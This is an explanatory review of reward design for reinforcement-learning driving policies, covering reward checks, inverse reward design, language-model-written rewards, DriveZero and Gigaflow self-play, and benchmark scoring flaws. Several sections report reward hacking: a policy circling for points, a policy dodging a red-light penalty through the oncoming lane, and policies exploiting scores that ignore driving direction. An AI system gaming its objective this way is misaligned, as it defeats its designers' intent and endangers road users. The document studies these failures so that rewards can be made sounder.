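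A developer might object that a crash penalty of 100 million would stop the policy from learning to drive at all. An untrained policy crashes constantly, so with such a large penalty it would learn to stand still and never get the practice it needs.

Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they argue against solving it with a permanently small penalty. A given penalty has a weaker discouraging effect on a policy that drives better, so it would have to rise as the policy improves, even though how bad a crash is does not depend on the driver's skill. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, perhaps one trained by imitation, or setting the true penalty first and treating any reduction as temporary shaping. In the second approach, the penalty starts small and rises during training to its true value, so that the policy eventually learns from the intended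 reward.

They proposed this schedule without testing it, and a policy near the target would rarely incur the 100-million-point penalty during training. A simulated car moving at 10 metres per second, with ten steps a second, takes a billion steps to cover a million kilometres, and such a policy would incur the penalty about once in that distance. The self-play teacher that Rowe and colleagues trained for 25 billion steps could have incurred it about 25 times, but most published training runs are far shorter.

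### Loopholes, omissions and double counting

The fourth check, for loopholes, usually requires a trained policy. If the policy repeatedly does something undesirable, the developer compares its total reward with what it would have received for the same drive without that behavior. If the drive with the undesirable behavior scores higher, the reward function is at fault. In one well-known loophole, an agent is rewarded for moving forward but not penalized for moving back, so it drives in circles collecting points.

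A developer can spot some loopholes before training. Suppose a developer wants the policy to learn the ban quickly and adds 2 points for every second it waits at a red light. The reward function subtracts 1 point for each second of delay, so the policy gains a net 1 point per second of waiting. It could increase its total reward by slowing down on the approach to green lights until they turn red. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the researchers had noticed them during development and adjusted the reward. Later examples of reward hacking show that subtler loopholes can remain after development.

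The fifth check is for missing attributes. If a reward omits an attribute, as CARLA's did with red lights, training gives the policy no incentive to account for it. A reward that covers progress and collisions but not comfort can produce a policy that brakes and accelerates violently.

The sixth check is for redundant attributes, which count the same outcome twice. For example, a collision penalty and a charge for repairs both include damage to the car. If the company's reward already subtracts 25 points for any traffic violation, and a developer subtracts another 25 for turning right at red, the total penalty is 50 points. The policy then waits up to 50 seconds, which a developer couldn't predict from either weight alone.

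The seventh check is whether developers chose the weights by trial and error, which means training a policy, seeing it do something they dislike, changing a weight and training again. Researchers from eight of the papers described their process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had worked this way. Trial and error can produce a reward that works only with the training algorithm, training time and roads the developers happened to use. Knox and colleagues consider it appropriate for tuning a separate shaping reward. They also accept it when watching a policy changes the developers' view of what good driving is, as long as the developers revise the reward only to match that new view.

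The eighth check is whether the developers have written down the whole problem, including when a drive ends, how long a time step lasts and how much later rewards count. Only one of the ten papers studied in detail did so thoroughly. These details can change whether a policy turns at a red light. Suppose the reward function deducts 1 point per second of travel, or 0.1 points per step at ten steps a second. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the total deduction for future travel time cannot exceed 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 points. An immediate 25-point penalty for turning at red therefore always outweighs the points saved by turning, and the policy never does it. Without discounting, the policy turns whenever doing so saves more than 25 seconds. A developer who changes γ for technical reasons could therefore also change whether the car obeys the ban on turning at red.

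### Treating the written reward as evidence

All of these checks rely on someone thinking of the right drives to compare. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a method meant to protect a robot from situations its designer never thought of. The method treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

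They illustrate this with a robot that crosses a grid of dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer writes a reward that works well on such grids but forgets that lava exists. Because these grids contain no lava, any weight on it, whether −10, 0 or +10, would have led to the same behaviour. The weight the designer wrote is therefore no evidence of whether the robot should avoid lava.

To express this mathematically, let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote and w* the weights that would capture what the designer wants. The method assumes

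P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × E[w* · φ])

The expectation E[w* · φ] is the average true reward that a robot earns when it follows the written weights in the designer's test situations. The formula assumes that a designer is more likely to write weights that produce good behaviour there, and a larger β stands for a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w*, given the written weights. The robot draws a sample of these possibilities and chooses the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. Some of the sampled weights penalise lava heavily, so the robot goes around it.

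In the experiments, 5% of the squares in the test grids were lava. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when the designer had provided no way to recognise lava and the robot received only 50 numbers describing each square. The task became much harder when the robot first had to sort every square into a known type, because it could mistake lava for the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues supplied the faulty rewards themselves instead of testing the method with human designers, and they note that a robot this cautious would also avoid pleasant surprises. The method also assumes that some weighted sum of the available measurements approximates the true reward.

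The method would not help the company with its ban. Before the ban, the developers' tests would have included many red lights with a clear gap, and their reward had no penalty for turning. The method would correctly treat this as evidence that they approved of the turn. It infers one fixed set of wishes from past evidence, but the council has since changed what the company should want. A person still has to recognise the change and write a new reward for situations with red lights.

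### Finding the situations where a reward fails

He and Dragan built on inverse reward design to help the designer during development. Designers normally write a reward, run into a situation where it fails, revise it and carry on. In assisted reward design, a program looks for the next situation to show them:

1. The designer writes a reward that works in a small set of situations.
2. The program uses the formula above to estimate which true rewards are plausible.
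3. It samples new situations and calculates how much the designer's answer to each would be likely to reduce the remaining uncertainty.
4. The designer sees the most informative one and revises the reward, and the program repeats the process.

He and Dragan tried this on a simulated three-lane highway, where a car had to merge into the left lane around two other vehicles and two traffic cones. The reward was a weighted sum of six attributes, such as speed, distance from other cars and steering effort. They first replaced the designer with a program that was given the true weights and made random errors when writing its own. This let them measure *regret*, the reward lost by following the estimated weights instead of the true ones. They scaled regret so that 0 meant the best possible drive in a situation and 1 the worst.

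Over nine rounds, the assisted method reached lower regret than choosing situations at random or choosing those with the most obstacles close to the car. It also beat using the designer's latest reward as written. Some of the most useful situations looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward led the car to crash.

The researchers then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. The experts' true reward was unknown, so He and Dragan counted faults such as collisions, speeding and leaving the road. Rewards designed with the method's situations caused the fewest faults on average. Some of the cases that experts rated worst, including several near misses, contained no countable fault.

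This kind of search could help with the ban by finding a long red light on an empty street, where a penalty of 25 fails, but only if the simulated situations include traffic lights with different timings. The developer would also have to add an attribute for turning at red, and the program would then have to recalculate what every earlier reward implies. Rewards written before the ban would still count as approval of the turn, so the developer would have to discard or redo any that involved red lights. The experiments by He and Dragan did not include a change in the designer's goals.

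The method is also limited by the amount of computation it needs. Each round compared 500 possible rewards in 64 situations, which required solving 32,000 planning problems and took four minutes on the simple highway. If each problem had to be solved with RL, He and Dragan consider the direct approach intractable.

### Describing bad driving in a sentence

Another option is to let a pretrained language or vision model supply the reward from a description. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *LORD*, describe what the car should avoid, because "drive safely" has no single appearance while a collision is easy to picture. Their system turns the sentence "a collision is happening" into a list of numbers, and does the same with an image, a video or a written description of the current traffic. It measures how similar the two lists are and gives the policy

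reward = 1 − similarity

The reward rises as the scene gets further from a collision. The system runs only during training, so the finished policy drives without it.

Ye and colleagues trained policies in a simple highway simulator and tested each one 17 times in three levels of traffic, counting a run as a success if the car avoided collisions for 30 steps. In the densest traffic, the video version that used a description of the bad outcome succeeded in 14 runs, while a similar policy rewarded for matching "White car drives safely" succeeded in 10. The numbers were 11 and 5 with still images and 10 and 4 with text, so describing the bad outcome worked better in all three comparisons.

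LORD's advantage over simpler rewards is less clear. A policy that received a constant reward for every step it survived succeeded in 9 of the 17 densest runs, and one that also earned points for speed succeeded in 10. In the traffic used for training, the constant-reward policy and all three versions of LORD had perfect scores. LORD's cars covered 25% to 32% less distance in that traffic than the car rewarded for speed. Adding a speed reward to the text version made up nearly all of the difference.

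People still had to do much of the work. For the image and video versions, they replaced the simulator's coloured rectangles with pictures of cars and reworded the sentence to mention a white car and a blue one. For the text version, they wrote a program that calculated the time to a collision and put it into words.

In principle, the company could revise the objective by adding one sentence, such as "the white car is turning right at a red light". Ye and colleagues mention red-light violations as a possible extension, but their simulator had no traffic lights. The company would need to check that the similarity score distinguishes a turn on red from the same turn on green. It would also have to decide how many seconds of delay a given difference in similarity is worth, which brings back the problem of weighing violations against delay.

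### Letting a language model write the reward

A language model can also write the reward function as ordinary code, which developers can read and check. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tried this in a realistic racing game. They gave the model the goal "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship" and a description of the data available from the game.

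In each round, the model wrote ten reward functions with their weights. A filter kept five, and the researchers trained a policy on each. A second model compared the five policies in pairs, using video and driving data, and picked the best. A researcher watched that policy and wrote down its faults, and the first model used the comments to revise the code. After four rounds, the researchers trained a final policy for longer.

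They repeated the whole process ten times and compared the results with GT Sophy, a champion-level racing policy whose reward experts had refined by hand. A policy counted as valid if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy policies. All ten were valid, and three finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model wrote the comments instead of a person, three of the ten were valid and one beat GT Sophy. With human comments but one reward function per round, eight were valid and one beat GT Sophy.

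The model comparing policies agreed with human judges 74% of the time, nearly as often as the judges agreed with one another (79%). It could therefore do some of the watching, but the person's comments greatly affected whether the cars raced cleanly.

Choosing weights remained difficult. All 200 reward functions that Ma and colleagues analysed included terms for collisions, track limits and forward progress. The researchers could make nearly any of them give almost the same scores as the best one by changing only the weights. When they retrained two poor performers with weights adjusted this way, one improved, while the other gained places in the race but collided more often.

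To test new objectives, Ma and colleagues changed the goal to driving in reverse, and then to drifting as much as possible. The people who watched judged that one run of the process was enough for each goal. Of these experiments, this one most resembles a change of rules, because people supplied a new sentence and comments on the results without recording any new driving. Each change still required training from the beginning. A full GT Sophy training run takes about ten days on one high-end graphics processor and a dozen game consoles. The 20 shorter runs and the final one would take about 50 days in total on the same equipment, although developers with more machines could do many of them at once.

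## Training a driver by reward instead of human trajectories

To learn from a reward function, a policy must practise under it, often for billions of steps. Several groups have now trained policies on that scale in simulation without human paths to copy. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from a team at the carmaker Xiaomi, describes one that scores slightly higher than human drivers on the NAVSIM benchmark, though its reward has no term for red lights.

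### Learning to drive before learning to see

Most of these systems are trained in two stages. Developers first turn maps or logs into a simulator that represents traffic as numbers: the position, size and speed of every road user, the course of every lane and sometimes the colour of every light. They use RL to train a policy in this simulator. Researchers call this policy *privileged* because it receives exact information that a real car would not have. It then serves as the teacher for a second policy, the student, which learns to reproduce its behaviour from camera images. This transfer is called distillation. Rowe and colleagues used a version of this method for their self-play student. Lim, Lee and colleagues note in *PlanRL* (2026) that Roach, an earlier CARLA system, showed that an RL teacher could replace human demonstrations.

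Training the camera policy directly by RL would take far more computation. At every step, the simulator would have to produce a realistic image and a large vision network would have to process it, as Xiong, Li and colleagues explain in *TerraTransfer* (2026). If the two jobs together took 10 milliseconds, the roughly 52 billion steps that Xiaomi's teacher practised would take more than 16 years on one graphics processor (GPU), or two months on the 96 GPUs that the team used. Without images, the training took 21 hours. Faster rendering may narrow this gap, and the Xiaomi team cites a recent system, Pictura, that runs self-play directly on camera-like images.

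### DriveZero's practice worlds

The Xiaomi team calls its teacher DriveRL and its camera student DriveZero. DriveRL trains in simulated worlds built from 922,703 scenes in the nuPlan logs. Each world starts from a recorded moment, and the policy then drives for up to 22 seconds, making five decisions a second. The simulator runs 196,608 of these worlds at once.

At each step, DriveRL receives the recent movements of up to 95 other road users, up to 256 pieces of the map with the colour of any traffic light attached, and two points to head for. It outputs two numbers that set how quickly the car's acceleration and steering angle change.

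The surrounding vehicles replay their recorded paths in half of the worlds and move according to a car-following formula in the other half. Pedestrians always follow their recorded paths. Because sudden braking is rare in the logs, the simulator also makes a few of the vehicles ahead brake to a stop without warning.

Some road users enter a recording partway through. If DriveRL has driven somewhere the human did not, a new road user could appear on top of it. The simulator therefore adds the road user only if DriveRL is within 5 metres of the human's recorded position and within 20 degrees of the human's recorded heading, and only if the new road user would not hit anything.

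### Small steps away from the old policy

DriveRL starts with random parameters and learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method. The current policy drives in all the worlds, and PPO uses that batch of results to adjust the policy.

PPO's distinguishing feature is a limit on how much each update can change the policy. Suppose the policy had a 10% chance of changing lanes in some situation, and changing lanes went well. PPO raises that probability to about 12% and then stops, because the team set the limit at a fifth of the old value. The limit matters because the batch of results comes from the old policy's driving. A much-changed policy would get into situations that the batch hardly covers, so the algorithm would be adjusting it on poor evidence. After four passes through the batch, PPO discards the data and lets the updated policy drive again. DriveRL's training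 repeated this cycle 2,400 times.

### Six scores multiplied together

The reward for each step is

r = h + (1 − d) × (g + q₁q₂q₃q₄q₅q₆ / 110)

Here h is the penalty for a hard event, which is 1 point for a collision and, for leaving the road, an amount that starts from 2 points and depends on speed. The value of d is 1 if a hard event ends the run at this step and 0 otherwise. When a hard event ends the run, the car gets no other reward in that step. The goal bonus g is 0.5 points when the car first comes within 1.5 metres of its goal.

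The six q's are scores between 0 and 1 for lane crossing, position relative to the centreline, the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. A run has 110 steps, so dividing by 110 makes a perfect run worth 1 point. Multiplying the scores prevents good ones from making up for a bad one. If five scores are 1 and time to collision scores 0.2, the step earns 20% of the maximum, whereas averaging the six would give it 87%. The drawback is that a car that moves over to give a cyclist room may lower its centreline score, which then reduces the reward for everything else it does well. Staying near the centreline is one of the habits that Knox and colleagues warned developers against rewarding.

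We can apply Knox and colleagues' checks to this equation on paper. It has no term for speed or distance, so only the goal bonus rewards the car for driving anywhere. If a stationary car in its lane gets full marks on all six scores, and we ignore discounting, staying parked earns 1 point, arriving safely earns 1.5 and crashing halfway earns −0.5. The reward passes the check that most older rewards failed, because staying parked scores higher than crashing.

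DriveRL's indifference point is (1 + 0.5)/(1.5 + 0.5) = 0.75, so the reward favours driving whenever the chance of arriving exceeds 75%. By the earlier formula, that is one crash per 3.5 run lengths, or about every 770 metres for a car averaging 10 metres per second. The trained policy is much safer than this, scoring 97.4 to 98.9 out of 100 for avoiding collisions in nuPlan's tests. It can usually arrive without taking a serious risk, so the low indifference point matters only when it must choose between risking a crash and not arriving.

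### Red lights outside the reward

DriveRL receives the colour of traffic lights as input. In a separate test with a smaller training setup, a policy given this information scored 0.3 to 1.9 points higher on all six of nuPlan's tests than one without it, even though neither was penalised for running red lights. A light's colour helps predict when cross traffic will move, which is useful for avoiding collisions.

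The team then added a red-light objective to the reward. The share of scenes in which the policy ran a red light, counting only those where the human had obeyed it, fell from 3.88% to 2.03%. All six nuPlan scores also fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. nuPlan's score does not count red-light violations, so a policy that waits at a red light can lose progress points without earning any for obeying. The headline results come from a version of DriveRL without the red-light objective.

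When the teacher policy of Lim and colleagues commits a traffic infraction in CARLA, the run ends and the policy receives a penalty of 1 plus its speed in metres per second. Their reward also lowers the car's target speed for red lights and stop signs, so the policy gets more reward by slowing down before the line.

### Trying an action before taking it

DriveRL assigns probabilities to a range of possible actions, and the car normally takes the most probable one. In a variant with *test-time search*, a program samples up to 63 alternatives from the same range and simulates one second of driving after each, assuming that other road users keep turning and accelerating at their current rates. The program then adds the discounted rewards for that second to the critic's estimate of the rewards that would follow.

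The car switches from its most probable action to the best alternative only if the alternative's total is more than 0.03 points higher. Perfect driving earns that much in about two-thirds of a second. A smaller difference could come from errors in the simulation or the critic.

DriveRL averaged 93.01 out of 100 across nuPlan's six closed-loop tests without the search and 93.57 with it. Most of the gain required many candidates; with eight, the average was only 93.12.

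Both versions beat the recorded human drives overall, but three of the six comparisons are unfair to the humans. In those three, the other cars react to the policy's car, while the human recording cannot respond to them, so the human score drops to between 69 and 80. In the three tests with replayed traffic, the humans scored 93.5, 86.0 and 94.0, and DriveRL without search scored 95.2, 90.0 and 94.5.

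### Passing the driving on to a camera policy

DriveZero, the student, never drives during training. The logs contain camera images and exact positions for each moment. The team gives the positions to DriveRL, lets it drive for four seconds among replayed traffic and saves the path. DriveZero receives the images from four cameras, the car's own motion and a route command, and proposes 64 paths. Training adjusts only the proposal closest to DriveRL's path, so the others can represent different manoeuvres.

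A separate part of the network, the scorer, predicts each proposal's score on six components of PDMS. The car follows the proposal with the highest predicted total.

The student's vision network learned to reproduce the features that four existing vision models compute from an image, so nobody had to label lanes or vehicles to train it.

DriveRL can also drive to other destinations from the same starting point. The team can therefore ask for a right turn in a scene where the human went straight on, and change the student's route command to match. The team compared three sources of paths, using a smaller vision network:

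| Paths the student learned from | PDMS |
|---|---|
| Human drivers | 93.92 |
| DriveRL, same destinations | 93.61 |
| DriveRL, with added destinations | 94.41 |

A student trained on DriveRL's paths performed slightly worse than one trained on human paths to the same destinations. DriveRL's advantage as a teacher was that it could supply paths that were not in the logs.

### Ahead of the human on progress

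With the larger vision network, DriveZero matched the human score on NAVSIM's main test. DriveZero-Scale, which trained on an extra 237,000 simulated scenes, exceeded it.

| Driver | PDMS | No collision | On drivable area | Time to collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 94.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 |
| DriveZero | 94.8 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 93.1 |
| DriveZero-Scale | 95.3 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 92.5 |
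| DriveRL, exact positions | 95.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 91.5 |

All three policies did worse than the humans on each safety measure and better on progress, so how they rank against the humans depends on how PDMS weighs safety against progress. The humans' perfect safety scores are also partly due to how NAVSIM selects scenes. In the Xiaomi team's illustrated examples, the human hesitates or stays stopped although the road ahead is clear, while DriveZero-Scale drives on.

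On NAVSIM's harder test, which includes shifted starting positions, DriveZero scored 51.5 EPDMS and DriveZero-Scale 57.1. The self-play student model from Rowe and colleagues scored 50.1, and ZTRS, which also learned without human paths, scored 48.1. The best competing camera policy trained on human paths scored 54.6, also with extra simulated scenes. In HUGSIM's closed-loop tests, the extra scenes raised DriveZero's average from 39.4 to 46.6, compared with 38.5 for the student model from Rowe and colleagues.

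Xiaomi has also deployed DriveRL, the teacher, on a small fleet of real cars, where it received positions from the cars' own detection and mapping software. Xiaomi did not deploy DriveZero, the camera student. The team trained the deployed version of DriveRL on its own logs, using self-play and adding errors from real perception to the input. It then published a video of the car driving on a crowded urban road. The *DriveZero* paper reports no distance driven, number of human interventions or accident rate for the fleet, so the demonstration shows only that the policy can control a real car in dense traffic.

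### Human driving inside a system without demonstrations

DriveRL and DriveZero are not penalised for departing from a human path, and in that sense they are trained without supervision from demonstrations. But DriveRL's training goals still come from recorded driving. They are positions that the human driver reached later in the log, although the simulator moves about half of them to the centre of a nearby lane. A route planner supplies the goals only when the policy is in use.

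In the city that bans right turns on red, suppose a recorded driver made one when it was still legal. DriveRL's goal for that scene is likely to lie around the corner, and the policy earns 0.5 points for reaching it before the run ends. A policy that waits for green loses this bonus if the light stays red too long. The goal can therefore reward the policy for following the old rule, even though the policy never copied the driver's turn. The reward doesn't otherwise penalize waiting, so, ignoring discounting, a penalty above 0.5 points for the banned turn would outweigh the bonus.

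The scorer could also lead the student to break a rule that its teacher obeys. It learned from PDMS, which counts progress but not red-light violations. Suppose the company retrains DriveRL to wait at every red light. Training moves only the closest of the student's 64 proposals towards the teacher's path, so another proposal may still turn on red. If the way is clear, the scorer may rate that proposal higher because it makes more progress, and the student would then turn.

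### Practising against copies of itself

Replayed and formula-driven cars do not improve during training, but self-play traffic drives better as the policy improves. *TerraZero* (2026) calls this an automatic curriculum because nobody has to design harder situations by hand.

The best-known example is Gigaflow, the simulator that Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. It generates 42 years of driving per hour on one machine with eight GPUs. Training used no human data, took ten days and covered 1.6 billion kilometres, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026). Ten days at Gigaflow's hourly rate is about 10,000 years of driving. The trained policy scored between 92 and 99 out of 100 on three CARLA benchmarks and 93.8 on one of nuPlan's reactive tests, where DriveRL later scored 94.3. In situations recorded by Waymo, it scored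 99.2% on an aggregate measure that Gigaflow's developers defined themselves, while the human recordings scored at most 99.1%.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that in simulation the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. The traffic in that test was made up of copies of the same policy, so the figure may not carry over to roads full of people. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* trained policies by self-play for 100 billion steps and tested them among copies of themselves and among cars controlled by formulas. That much training did not by itself make them generalise from one kind of traffic to the other. Gigaflow counters the problem with reward conditioning, which fills the traffic with drivers who have different priorities. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch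 of human data*, instead add 30 minutes of human driving, because pure self-play can settle on conventions that people do not share.

Gigaflow's policy needs exact positions, but Xiong and colleagues adapted the approach to cameras. Their teacher policy trained by self-play for 96 hours on 16 GPUs and covered 2.4 billion kilometres. They used nuPlan's maps but none of its recorded drives. Instead, the simulator placed cars on lanes at random and chose destinations by following connected lanes for 20 to 100 metres.

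The student uses the part of the teacher that chooses actions, but a vision network replaces the parts that process the road and the other vehicles. The teacher compresses its list of objects into a few dozen numbers before it acts, so the vision network was trained to produce suitable numbers directly instead of detecting every object and passing the teacher a list. One part of the training made the student's action probabilities match the teacher's, and another made the student treat two scenes as similar when the teacher did. The student scored 0.49 out of 1 in HUGSIM with both parts and about 0.31 with either one alone.

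The teacher scored 0.52 using exact positions, and the best published imitation-trained competitor scored 0.45. In the hardest tier, where other cars may deliberately hit the policy's car, the competitor scored higher, 0.26 to 0.15. Xiong's team changed parts of HUGSIM's scoring to judge the path actually driven, so these figures are not comparable with DriveZero's.

The student learned from 51 hours of images paired with exact positions. When the researchers collected the images with a car that took random actions, the results were broadly similar, because the teacher supplied the right action for each scene. Images from before a rule change could therefore still be useful if the teacher follows the new rule. However, this teacher's published reward has no term for traffic lights, and Xiong and colleagues list signalled intersections among its limitations.

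### Which traffic rules appeared without a reward

A policy that can learn to drive without demonstrations might also discover traffic rules that nobody wrote into its reward. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tested this with policies that they hope to use on real roads in Tartu, Estonia. They followed Gigaflow's approach on a detailed map of the city, with up to 32 cars starting at random places in each scene.

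Sisask and colleagues' reward gives points for reaching waypoints, keeping to the lane and moving forwards. It subtracts points for collisions, hitting the road edge, harsh acceleration and crossing a stop line at a red light. It has no terms for giving way at other stop lines, giving way to pedestrians or choosing which lane to turn from. They then built test scenes on the Tartu map to see how their better policy behaved.

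| Situation | Scenes | What the policy did |
|---|---|---|
| Must turn, but starts in the wrong lane | 128 | Changed to the correct lane first in all but one |
| Side road with a stop line meets main road | 63 | No collisions, but the main-road car gave way in 59% |
| Pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk | 64 | Stopped in 39% |
| Pedestrian already crossing | 64 | Stopped in 14%, passed behind the pedestrian in 71%, drove across in front in 15% |

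Turning from the correct lane was the most reliable behavior. The reward had no term for it, but the map probably helped. The simulator generates waypoints by following lanes that legally connect, and the policy earns points for staying aligned with a lane, so legal turns earn the most reward. However, the policy often changed lanes only one to three seconds before a left turn, which is later than a good human driver would.

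The stop lines had almost no effect on which car gave way. When the researchers hid the lines from the policy and repeated all 63 scenes, the same car gave way in 62. The cars had learned to avoid each other without learning who has priority. Similarly, the policy mostly avoided pedestrians in its way, but usually drove past those who were waiting.

The same gap appeared at stop signs in CARLA. Sisask and colleagues had deliberately left out a penalty for not stopping, because their map does not distinguish stop signs from the more common yield signs, and a car should not stop at a yield sign when nobody is coming. They watched 117 of the resulting violations. In 62%, the car had no other vehicle to deal with. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

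### A way around the stop line

The reward did include a penalty for running red lights, but the policy sometimes avoided it. The simulator draws each stop line across the incoming lane only, so the policy could move into the oncoming lane, drive past the end of the line and enter the intersection on red without losing any points. This is *reward hacking*, and the resulting behaviour is more dangerous than the offence the penalty was meant to prevent.

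Sisask and colleagues found this behaviour in about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected in CARLA. The rest occurred because the policy was trained and tested under different definitions of running a red light. The simulator used for training penalised a car for touching the line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car has crossed the line but is not fully inside the intersection when the light changes.

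Gigaflow ran very few red lights on the same benchmarks, although Sisask and colleagues believe that its traffic-light reward was very similar to theirs. They could not explain the difference. Their networks had about a tenth as many parameters and much less training. Their overall driving scores on CARLA were between 17 and 30, compared with 92 to 99 for Gigaflow. A larger and better-trained policy might not use the loophole, but the reward would still permit it.

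The researchers suggest an additional penalty for driving through an intersection while the light is red. This would penalise a car that gets around the light by using the oncoming lane, but it could also penalise one that entered legally and is still clearing the intersection when the light changes. To avoid this, the simulator would need to record the colour of the light when each car entered, whichever lane it used. The researchers do not know how to write a reward for some other rules. For example, they have not found a general way to calculate whether a car gave way at a stop line, and they suggest learning such behaviour from human data.

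### Training again for the ban

Self-play is least likely to discover rules such as a ban on right turns at red. The ban applies even when nobody is near and the turn would cause no collision, so a policy can practise for 10,000 years without being given a reason to obey it. The company therefore has to write the rule into the reward.

If a city bans right turns on red, the company may need to make only a small edit to its reward. The reward of Sisask and colleagues penalises every crossing of the stop line on red, whichever way the car is going. While the city still allowed right turns on red, such a reward would have needed an exemption for them. The company could delete the exemption and retrain, after checking that a right-turning car cannot avoid the line, for instance by cutting across a petrol station on the corner.

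Training takes days. DriveRL needed 21 hours on 96 GPUs, and DriveZero-Scale another 38 hours on 16. Nobody would have to record driving under the new rule first. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports a related adaptation, in which a policy adjusts to an unfamiliar city by self-play on that city's map. With the ban, the reward changes instead of the map.

With a system like Xiaomi's, the company would also have to replace the goals taken from drivers who turned on red and train the scorer to account for traffic lights. The new term might not prevent every violation, since the red-light objective in Xiaomi's experiment removed just under half of them. To measure the rest, the company would have to change the violation rate, because Xiaomi's version excludes scenes in which the human also broke the rule. If the company applied the ban to its old logs,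 that filter would remove every scene in which the recorded driver had turned right on red, the scenes where the policy is most likely to do the same.

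## When a higher score is not better driving

DriveZero scores higher than human drivers on PDMS, which some developers now use as a training reward. A policy trained to raise a score can do so by driving better or by exploiting what the score leaves out, and the total alone does not show which happened.

### Scoring two plans by hand

PDMS combines five subscores, each between 0 and 1:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

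- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the policy's car causes a collision with a road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area.
- EP (ego progress) compares the distance covered along the route with what PDM-Closed, a planner built from hand-written rules, could cover safely.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if, at any moment, the car would hit something within one second by holding its speed and heading, according to *iPad* (2025).
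- C (comfort) is 0 if acceleration, turning or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, exceeds a fixed limit.

The first two are gates, because a zero in either makes the whole score zero. The other three form a weighted average.

Suppose a car comes up behind a slow delivery van, and PDM-Closed could cover 40 metres in the next four seconds. In plan A, the car stays behind the van and covers 24 metres. In plan B, it overtakes and covers all 40, but cuts back in so sharply that its time to collision briefly drops to 0.9 seconds. Both plans pass every other check.

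Plan A: 1 × 1 × (5 × 0.6 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 12 = 0.83

Plan B: 1 × 1 × (5 × 1 + 5 × 0 + 2 × 1) / 12 = 0.58

If plan B had clipped the kerb, it would have scored 0. If it had left a little more room before pulling in, it would have scored 1, higher than plan A. Plan B would score the same whether it overtook in an oncoming lane or in a lane going its own way, because PDMS gives no weight to driving direction.

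### What EPDMS adds

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, set out the extended score that NAVSIM's second version uses:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

Driving direction (DDC) and traffic lights (TLC) become gates. *CodeWAM* (2026) gives the default limits. Outside intersections, driving 2 metres against traffic within one second halves the score, and driving 6 metres reduces it to zero. Entering an area closed by a red light also reduces the score to zero. A car loses the lane-keeping term (LK) if it stays more than half a metre from the centreline for two seconds. History comfort (HC) includes the car's motion just before the plan begins, and extended comfort (EC) measures whether successive plans are consistent.

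EPDMS also has a filter based on the recorded human driver. If the driver scored zero on one of these checks in a scene, every policy gets full marks for it there. Cao and colleagues added the filter so that policies wouldn't lose points for labelling errors, or for sensible manoeuvres such as briefly using the opposite lane to get round an obstacle. They acknowledge that it could also hide real failures, since people don't always drive safely.

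The evidence that EPDMS predicts closed-loop performance does not extend to traffic lights. Across 83 planners, Cao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between EPDMS and nuPlan's closed-loop score, but they had to leave out the traffic-light, lane-keeping and extended-comfort terms because nuPlan has no equivalents. The benchmark's scenes also seem to test traffic lights very little, since a car that holds its speed and heading scores 99.3% for obeying them on the leaderboard's original scenes.

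Many researchers still report the older score. *ReactDrive* (2026), for example, uses PDMS with its default weights and lists driving direction separately.

### Behaviour that carries no weight

In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) examined how optimising a policy for a benchmark score affects its driving. They compared imitation-trained versions of published policies with later versions trained by RL or a similar method. They also altered individual plans to see whether the score would change. They identified three blind spots in the scoring.

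The first problem is that a score can omit something important, as PDMS omits driving direction. The researchers took plans that followed the route and shifted them sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres without changing their speed. In 37 scenes, they found 42 pairs in which the shifted plan drove against the traffic but matched the original on everything that PDMS counts. These shifted plans drove 8.80 metres the wrong way on average, and the mean difference in PDMS was 0.000019. When the researchers recalculated the scores with direction as a gate, the wrong-way plans scored 0.797 lower.

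These plans were constructed, so they show what PDMS allows, not what policies learn to do. To study learned behavior, Zhu's team examined the trained policies, including NoRD and the smaller of two versions of ReCogDrive, both of which used PDMS as their RL reward.

| Measure | ReCogDrive-2B, imitation → RL | NoRD, imitation → RL |
|---|---|---|
| PDMS | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.738 → 0.846 |
| Direction compliance | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.946 → 0.963 |
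| Lane keeping | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.813 → 0.827 |
| Heading jitter (radians) | 0.50 → 1.69 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

Heading jitter is the sum of the changes in a plan's turning rate from one half-second to the next, so a plan that wobbles has high jitter. ReCogDrive-2B's jitter more than tripled while its PDMS rose. NoRD improved on all four measures.

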